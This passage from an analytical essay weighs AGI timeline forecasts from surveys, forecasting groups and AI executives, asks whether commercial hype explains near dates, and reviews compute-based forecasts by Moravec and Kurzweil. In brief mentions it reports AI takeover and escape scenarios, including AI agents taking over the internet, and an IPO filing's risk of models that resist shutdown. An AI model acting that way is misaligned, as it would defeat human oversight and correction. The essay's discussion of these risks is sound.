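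The question also measures opinion about AGI rather than AGI itself, because the event counts as having happened when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. People already disagree about whether AGI exists, so agreement could come years after the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In an earlier survey, it asked panellists what share of their colleagues would choose a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, and the average expert guessed 23 per cent. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this guess is not a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, and the institute revised its report.

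The panel had not dated AGI in this way before, so changes in its views have to be measured with another question. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, and three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

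The medians here also leave out a good deal of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Members of the public tend to expect slower progress than experts do. The institute asked when an AI system's time horizon would reach eight hours, meaning that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. There is no sign in these answers that talk of imminent AGI has persuaded a large audience.

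A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates than either large group. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. AGI already existed according to 22.3 per cent of respondents, while 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

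The poll's definition is easier to meet than HLMI, and the poll came almost two years after the last AI Impacts survey, so both differences should produce earlier dates. It is hard to conclude more from 103 respondents, and their answers are an odd combination. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while two thirds thought it was already here or would be within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have held both views.

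### The earliest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. The title suggested more confidence than the group had. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that his median had already slipped to 2028. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

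The group's dates have moved in both directions since then. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Malcolm Murray, a writer of the International AI Safety Report, also said many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

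By August 2026 the group's timelines had shortened slightly again (AI Futures Project, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and in November they shortened sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

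Their main reason was a report by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

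The group then projected the trend forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in AI "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

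These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rely on what Anthropic and its staff have reported, and the METR estimate has a wide margin, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's model had also just assigned its own input a probability under 4 per cent, so it needs repair before its output deserves much weight. The group acknowledges that the model was wrong and that it has not settled why. It deserves credit for openly changing its forecasts in both directions, which someone merely promoting a date would have little reason to do.

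The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting to the METR report and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the report's evidence had been public for months, so people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier.

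Forecasts from the AI companies fall in the same few years. Legg's median for AGI is 2028, and Hassabis expects it in two to three years. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists his prediction alongside one from August 2025, when experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The two events differ, but both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and Clark is clearly more confident than they were that the effect will be large.

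OpenAI's best-known date is a target. HotNews.ro reports that Altman said in October 2025 that his company had an "internal goal" of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail completely at it. A target carries no probability, so restating this one as "OpenAI expects an automated researcher by March 2028" turns it into a forecast that Altman declined to make.

### How far the groups really disagree

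The table compares the current dates. If a forecaster gave a probability by a certain year but no median, the table shows the probability.

| Forecasters | Asked or stated | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
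| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for the expert panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 and since | AI does the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 2028 |
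| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The researchers' date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the expert panel's date for AGI, but the researchers' own answers differ by 56 years depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

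Some of the very early dates are early because they concern only AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. This research is largely digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have the data and a strong commercial reason to automate it. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A person could accept that date and still expect human-level AI decades later.

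Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts disagree. The AI Futures Project and the expert panel both made forecasts about white-collar work. The project's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires AI to beat the top human experts, while the panel's requires it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet the project's members put the event at around the end of 2027, and the panel's median is 2050. The panel's cost limit and its need for majority agreement could account for a few of those years, as could the timing, since the panel answered six months before the METR report. But that report led Eli Lifland to bring forward his median for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years, from roughly 2030 to 2027, and a similar revision by the panel would still leave its median in the 2040s.

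Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens after AI becomes good at software and research. The median expert expects AI to do a day's programming work fairly reliably by 2030 but AGI only in 2050, and so must believe that a great deal of difficult work lies between the two. The forecasters with the earliest dates think AI systems would do most of that work, and quickly. Published researchers are divided on this. In both 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave "about even" odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. However, the median respondent gave only a 20 per cent chance of a dramatic acceleration in technology worldwide in the first two years after HLMI.

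Views also vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

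People at the leading companies may expect faster progress because they see unreleased systems, because they gain from believing it, or because people who already believed it took the jobs. Whichever reason matters most, the explanation must also fit the change in published researchers' forecasts. Most of these researchers have no AI company to promote, yet between 2016 and 2024 their forecast of the time remaining until HLMI fell by more than half.

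## Commercial hype as the explanation

The heads of several AI companies expect human-level AI within two or three years, and their companies need enormous sums to build it. Many critics think this need explains the forecasts. In 2024 the research group AI Now called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere", and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes this description with approval. But critics who talk of hype can be making different claims, and the evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

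### Deception, motivated belief and amplification

Suppose a founder who is raising money says AGI is three years away. She may be lying, and privately expect it in twenty years or never. She may sincerely expect it in three years, but only because her company depends on it, and would have said fifteen if she had stayed at a university. Or she may have expected it in three years all along, and the money has only helped her forecast reach more people.

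| Version | What the speaker believes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A later date, or none | Later dates in private messages, internal plans or legal filings | Sacrifices that make sense only if the speaker believes the near date |
| Motivated belief | The near date, because it pays | Dates that move closer when people gain a stake and further away when they lose it | Near dates that people held before they had a stake |
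| Amplification | The near date, whether or not it pays | Equally near dates among people with no money behind them | Few near dates outside well-funded companies |

Showing that people at AI companies give earlier dates than other people do isn't enough to establish motivated belief, because the same pattern would appear if people who already expected AGI soon went to work on it. Private statements can mislead as well, because a founder has to persuade recruits and may exaggerate to them as much as to investors.

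### How a vague promise keeps attracting money

Borup and colleagues argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that expectations attract interest and investment to new technologies and give people a reason to coordinate their work. A promise can therefore help to bring about what it describes. Harro van Lente, a founder of this field, found with two colleagues that technologies with vague or general uses generate more varied and productive expectations than narrow ones. Belsunces Gonçalves explains that promoters of a general technology can rebrand it or change direction after a disappointment, whereas a product with one purpose, such as insulin, recovers less easily from failure.

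He builds his account of "deep hype" on this research. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Expectations rise around a product, investors rush in because they fear missing out, and disappointment often follows. Deep hype lasts longer because its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. They leave open what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Nobody can check such a promise today, so it can't fail a test that would stop people investing. Vivid stories about cured diseases or colonised galaxies make the promise feel concrete, and real products such as ChatGPT make it more credible. Venture capitalists have their own reason to join in, because they make their money from a few enormous successes, and he says they openly encourage founders to overpromise.

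The account has a difficulty with timing, because investors discount distant rewards. If an investor wants a return of *r* per year, a payoff of *V* in *t* years is worth

*V* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

today. At 15 per cent a year, a dollar that arrives in three years is worth 66 cents now, and a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth 6 cents. The nearer promise is worth almost eleven times as much. A promise that is safe from refutation because it lies decades away is therefore of little use in raising money, while one that is near enough to excite investors will soon face a test.

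Belsunces Gonçalves answers that promoters describe AGI as both near and distant. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 (two thousand days) or 2038 (five thousand). A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AGI could come as early as 2026 or much later, so his forecast, like Altman's, could not easily turn out wrong.

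But later forecasts fit the description less well. Legg's even odds, Clark's 60 per cent and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher are all tied to 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", yet Legg has kept the same date for fifteen years, and Hassabis has moved his closer, from 2030, which he gave in June 2025, to 2028 or 2029 now. Vague dates no longer protect these forecasters much, but a vague definition of AGI still might, since Legg and executives at other companies already disagree about whether it exists. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a financial test, under which AGI arrives when it has generated at least $100 billion in profits. That test can be checked against financial accounts, but it measures commercial success rather than intelligence.

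The theory of deep hype also assumes part of what is in dispute. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", though he earlier describes its feasibility as controversial. If engineers can build AGI within a few years, we would expect people who recognized this to make many of the same speeches and investments. His paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements by leading figures. He says that their shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but someone would have to compare each person's forecasts with the dates when that person was raising money to establish this.

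Other critics argue that the forecasts are wrong, whatever the forecasters' motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. If they are right, forecasts of transformation by 2028 are mistaken.

### Warnings as advertising

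Executives who sell AI also warn that it could kill everyone, and critics see this warning as a way of promoting the product. They argue that it implies the technology is immensely powerful, and that an investor who dismisses the danger will still remember the power. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and predictions of abundance both exaggerate what the machines can do.

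Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current problems such as biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. He argues that people who voice these worries gain moral standing as guardians of the future and a say in how governments regulate them. Some also gain a market, as with Altman, who has warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI and whose other ventures include Worldcoin, which offers an identity and financial system for the age of AI.

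Andreessen's complaint about "self-interested opportunists" is a version of the same charge. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that the rules these opportunists want would result in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". The leading companies do have reason to fear start-ups and open-source competitors. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

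If warnings of danger attract money, a company should stress them most to investors. Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering offers a test. The founders told prospective shareholders in a letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That sentence links power with danger, as the critics would predict. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Mowshowitz worries about AI more than most people, so he may find any company's warnings too mild. Still, if Anthropic thought talk of extinction attracted investors, it had good reason to say more about it in the filing. It seems more likely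 that the company expected such talk to frighten them.

### What there is to gain

The argument for hype as the main explanation has three premises:

1. People who predict human-level AI soon gain money, staff or attention by doing so.
2. Those gains shape what they say, whether they notice it or not.
3. Without the gains, far fewer people would predict near dates.

The sums of money are large enough to give AI companies a motive for hype. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to pay for AGI research. By June 2026 its latest valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic had raised $65 billion the month before. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, give Anthropic's valuation in that round as $965 billion.

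Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and similar claims. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

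But Anthropic's high valuation doesn't show that investors expect AGI by 2028, because its business is growing fast. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Tech Portal puts third-quarter revenue alone at almost $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times that annual figure, so buyers at that price must expect a lot more growth, but that doesn't mean they expect AGI by then.

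Events in the autumn suggest that investors were watching sales closely. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Saini and Wang report that in October, despite this dramatic near-term forecast, some investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed some of its finances. Sales growth had slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 46 per cent in the third. Share prices were also falling around the world, so the slowdown was probably not the only cause. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November, which took the company's value back to about $2 trillion.

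Predicting a near date may matter more for recruitment. A researcher who thinks somebody will build AGI within two years has a strong reason to join a company that might do it, and little reason to begin a five-year project elsewhere. Executives also get more attention by predicting a near date than by saying "some time this century". The first premise is therefore credible, although the valuations alone do not establish it.

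### Whether the gains shape the forecasts

Legg published his forecast in 2011, when few investors cared about AGI, but he is not a clear counterexample. He had helped to found DeepMind the year before, so he already had a stake in the idea. However, he had expected AGI for about nine years before he had anything to promote, and he probably helped to start DeepMind because he expected it. His forecast also stayed at 2028 as DeepMind grew from a start-up into the main AI laboratory of one of the world's largest companies. If financial interest were making his forecast earlier, we might expect the date to have moved as that interest grew.

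Executives with similar interests also say quite different things. Meta is spending heavily on AI and competing for the same researchers, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees in July 2026 that AI agents were advancing more slowly than expected, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Legg rejected the claim by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI that AGI already exists, although Google seems to have as much to gain from that claim as their companies do.

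A defender of the hype explanation can answer that these interests are not so similar. Meta earns its money from advertising and can survive a disappointment in AI, whereas Anthropic told investors that AI brings in "substantially all of our revenue", as Yeni Şafak reports. On this view, the companies that depend most on AI should have the most optimistic leaders. Zuckerberg and Amodei fit this pattern, but Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years even though Google also has a huge advertising business. A handful of executives can't settle the matter, but their forecasts show that a financial interest in AI does not lead every executive to predict the same date.

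Better evidence would come from people who act on their forecasts against their own interests. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many employees of these companies own shares or options, which could lose value if development slowed. But each signer risked little, because many others signed too and the slowdown might never happen.

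An Anthropic researcher resigned in September before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. The company was worth around a trillion dollars, so even a small holding could have been valuable. He may have put little value on the shares if he thought AI would soon kill everyone, but in that case he believed his own warning. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was not being deceptive. It is weaker evidence about timelines, since someone can think AI is very dangerous without expecting it to reach human level by 2028.

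Andreessen's suspicion applies to the letter too, because employees who own part of an established company would profit from rules that keep out its rivals. A licence that only a rich company can afford would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, but a limit on how fast companies may develop the most advanced systems would mostly bind those two companies and a few others, and would give smaller competitors time to catch up. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, as Yeni Şafak reports. Support for a slowdown is therefore harder to explain as self-interest than support for licensing.

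Some apparent sacrifices by executives also have a commercial explanation. Saini and Wang report that Altman decided in September not to take OpenAI public in 2026. He cited safety, and called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI was also waiting to see how the market received its rival. In June, Fortune had described talk that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's and its shares less in demand. A company in that position might well delay going public even if its chief executive had no worries about extinction.

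On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make before the pressure comes. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

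### What Anthropic told investors

In the United States, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over false statements in the document that registers those shares for sale. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. If executives had been making public claims they did not believe, their lawyers would have had good reason to remove those claims from the filing.

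The prospectus still made some very bold claims. Anthropic said it believed that abundant AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with effects greater than those of industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company also cited a research firm's estimate that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and called that figure probably too low. The world economy produced $118 trillion last year, so if the estimate covers six years, it comes to only about 3 per cent of global output over the period. Accepting that figure would give a reader no reason to expect human-level AI by 2028, but Anthropic evidently expects a larger impact.

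Anthropic also put the idea behind the earliest forecasts into its business plan. Mowshowitz takes the core of the plan to be "closing the loop", in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Clark, who gave this development a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028, is one of the founders who control the company. The plan doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is, but a company that privately thought the goal absurd would be taking a legal risk by describing it to investors in this way.

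Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet gave a period of six to twelve months. In the filing, the company said that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but the warnings that Boston 25 News quotes from it carry no date. It is hard to tell from the missing date whether the earlier forecast was sincere, because liability discourages people from stating uncertain forecasts as well as false ones. Someone who suspects deception could say that the company dropped the deadline once a false claim might cost money. A sincere forecaster would have dropped it too, since Amodei could honestly think a date likely and still not want to defend it in court if the event came two years late.

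*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, in International Business Times, reports that Anthropic does not expect revenue "to grow at comparable rates". This warning mostly reflects arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that the company thinks the transformation is not coming soon. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly fourteen times that of a year earlier. If the third quarter's annual pace of $68 billion grew at that rate for two more years, Anthropic would take in more than a tenth of the world's current output. Even someone who expected AGI in 2027 could predict that growth would slow.

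The long list of dangers in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of what anybody believes. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing spends 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. The risks include models that might "resist shutdown" and technology that might threaten humanity. But shareholders can sue a company for leaving out something important, so lawyers have reason to include a danger whether or not the executives take it seriously. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

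The bold claims are better evidence than the warnings, because they increase the company's legal exposure while the warnings reduce it. They are still limited evidence, because Anthropic introduced its claim about the global economy with "we believe", and a plaintiff would find it hard to prove that the company believed something else. Anthropic also told investors that it "cannot assure" them that it will achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times points out. The filing makes simple deception less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish motivated belief from amplification, because executives would sign it in good faith in either case.

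### Near dates from people with less to gain

If money were the main reason for predicting that AGI is near, such predictions should be rare among people with no AI company to promote. Very near dates are much rarer among them. Several company heads expect AGI about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert (2050) or median superforecaster (2047) does.

Yet the experts' median is three years later than the superforecasters'. If commercial interest were pulling the experts' dates forward, their median should be earlier, because the panel includes leaders of the AI industry, while superforecasters mostly have nothing to gain from AGI. This counts against a strong effect on the experts as a whole. It doesn't count against an effect on the executives, because the panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may be offsetting a few optimistic executives.

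The forecasts of the published researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed are harder to explain by hype. Each researcher's answer is one number in a group average and wins no investors, so the researchers have no reason to lie. Yet their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2042 in under three years. Motivated belief could have played some part, since a boom brings researchers jobs and grants. The companies' publicity could also have influenced people who gained nothing from it. If publicity had been the main cause, however, we might expect it to have affected the general public most, but the public expects slower progress than experts do.

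Comparisons between industry and academia are consistent with the hype explanation but do not confirm it. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were the more sceptical group, but the sample was small, and the question was about the effects of automating AI research rather than when human-level AI would arrive. To find out whether company researchers differ because of their shares, their access to unreleased systems or their earlier beliefs, someone would need to ask the same people before they joined a company, while they worked there, and after they had left and sold their shares.

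The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI systems. In November 2026, the group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Its members do gain attention from a dramatic forecast, and the definition of hype includes attention. But if gaining attention is enough to explain a prediction, the same explanation applies to everyone with an audience, including people who write books about AI hype. It then can't explain why some of these people predict 2027 and others expect it to take decades.

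The history of AI also weakens the case for a link between investment and predicted dates. Simon and Good predicted human-level AI within about twenty years at a time when there was hardly an AI industry to invest in. The expert-systems boom of the 1980s brought in billions of dollars, but there were few forecasts of human-level AI.

The third premise is therefore plausible for forecasts of 2027 or 2028, which are concentrated in the companies and a few small groups around them. It is much less plausible for forecasts of the 2040s, which many people with little or nothing to gain also make. Hype as amplification has better support, because money clearly affects whose dates the public hears. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the latest answers from researchers, which gave a date of 2042. During that time, anyone who followed the news heard dates from Altman, Hassabis and Clark.

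## Growth in computing as the explanation

Many people who expect human-level AI soon cite the growth of computing as their reason. The amount of computing that a given sum buys has grown roughly exponentially. These forecasters think machines become more capable mainly because they have more computing power. They also think the human brain does a finite amount of computing, which machines will one day match. They can then work out a date by estimating how much computing the brain does and how fast computing power grows. Someone who accepts this reasoning can make a confident forecast without having a financial interest in AI.

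The calculation is short. If computing has to grow by a factor *F*, and it grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

*T* = ln *F* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If human-level AI needs eight times as much computing as we have and computing doubles every year, the wait is ln 8 / ln 2, or three years.

### Adams and Moravec

People extrapolated in this way before there were computers or AI companies to promote. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

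Adams's date has passed, but people still make the mistake in his reasoning. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year never becomes infinite, in 2025 or any other year. It can become infinite at a definite date only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. An exponential curve also looks the same from every point on it, with a flat stretch behind and a steep climb ahead, so an observer in 1909 could feel on the verge of a transformation as easily as one today.

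The roboticist Hans Moravec had better data than Adams and a definite target. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy believed the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions at the time, and found it hopelessly slow even for that. He came to believe that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power" (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*).

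Moravec's best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

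Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of how much of Kasparov's brainpower went to chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded equally plausible.

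The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target. But Moravec pointed out that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do, so he asked when the target power would cost $1,000. The computing available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that rate, machines suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. He knew that engineers were predicting an end to the trend, but they had also predicted one in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, and progress had then sped up.

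Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) compared his graph with actual prices and found them fairly consistent, with computing about three times as expensive as the graph implied. She assumed prices fall about tenfold every four years. If that continued, $1,000 would have bought Moravec's 100 million MIPS in about 2023. But human-level robots did not arrive with the hardware, so McCarthy was right that something besides speed was missing.

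The way Moravec's estimates changed is also a little worrying. In the mid-1980s he put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second and thought a $10,000 computer would match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the brain's figure to 100 trillion and lowered the price to $1,000. He now needed a hundred times as much computing per dollar, yet his date was still about 2030. He had a good reason to keep it, because new data showed that computing prices were falling faster than before. But the faster fall in prices offset the higher requirement so neatly that it is hard to know how much he based the date on the data.

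### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

Moravec extrapolated a trend, and Ray Kurzweil tried to explain why it would continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this record, because earlier machines used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors instead of chips.

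Each of these technologies followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, and then leveling off as engineers ran out of ways to improve it. Kurzweil argued that whenever one technology levels off, another takes over, so the combined growth stays exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

Computing has so far moved through a succession of faster technologies, but that doesn't prove the succession will always continue. Other technologies have levelled off without a faster successor. Airliners, for example, fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil argues that computing is different because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether the help is enough to offset the increasing difficulty of each step.

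Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2023. If Grace's 2015 price had kept falling tenfold every four years, $1,000 would have bought about a six-hundredth of it in 2023. Kurzweil had assumed that special hardware would make brain-like calculations at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, which would shrink the shortfall to a factor of about six.

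Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the singularity come from his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument step by step. Kurzweil calculated that in the early 2030s the computers built each year would together match the computing capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, each year's new computers would have a billion times that capacity, and he placed the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts could not see why a transformation should require a billion times humanity's capacity, when machines equal to all of humanity would surely be disruptive too.

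Kurzweil's argument that machines will match people by 2029 has a more serious gap. He accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from copying the design of the brain. He argued that brain scanning and brain models were improving exponentially. But an exponential process can still take a century if it starts far enough from its goal, and AI Impacts notes that he never expressed the progress of software in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. The most capable systems came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, which owed little to brain scans. Even if machines do match people in 2029, Kurzweil will have been mostly wrong about how they got there.

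### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing it takes to *run* a mind. Modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes an enormous amount of computing. If the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, as Moravec thought, it performs about 10<sup>23</sup> in its first 32 years. OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult. Either the brain performs far more operations than Moravec estimated, or it learns far more from the same number.

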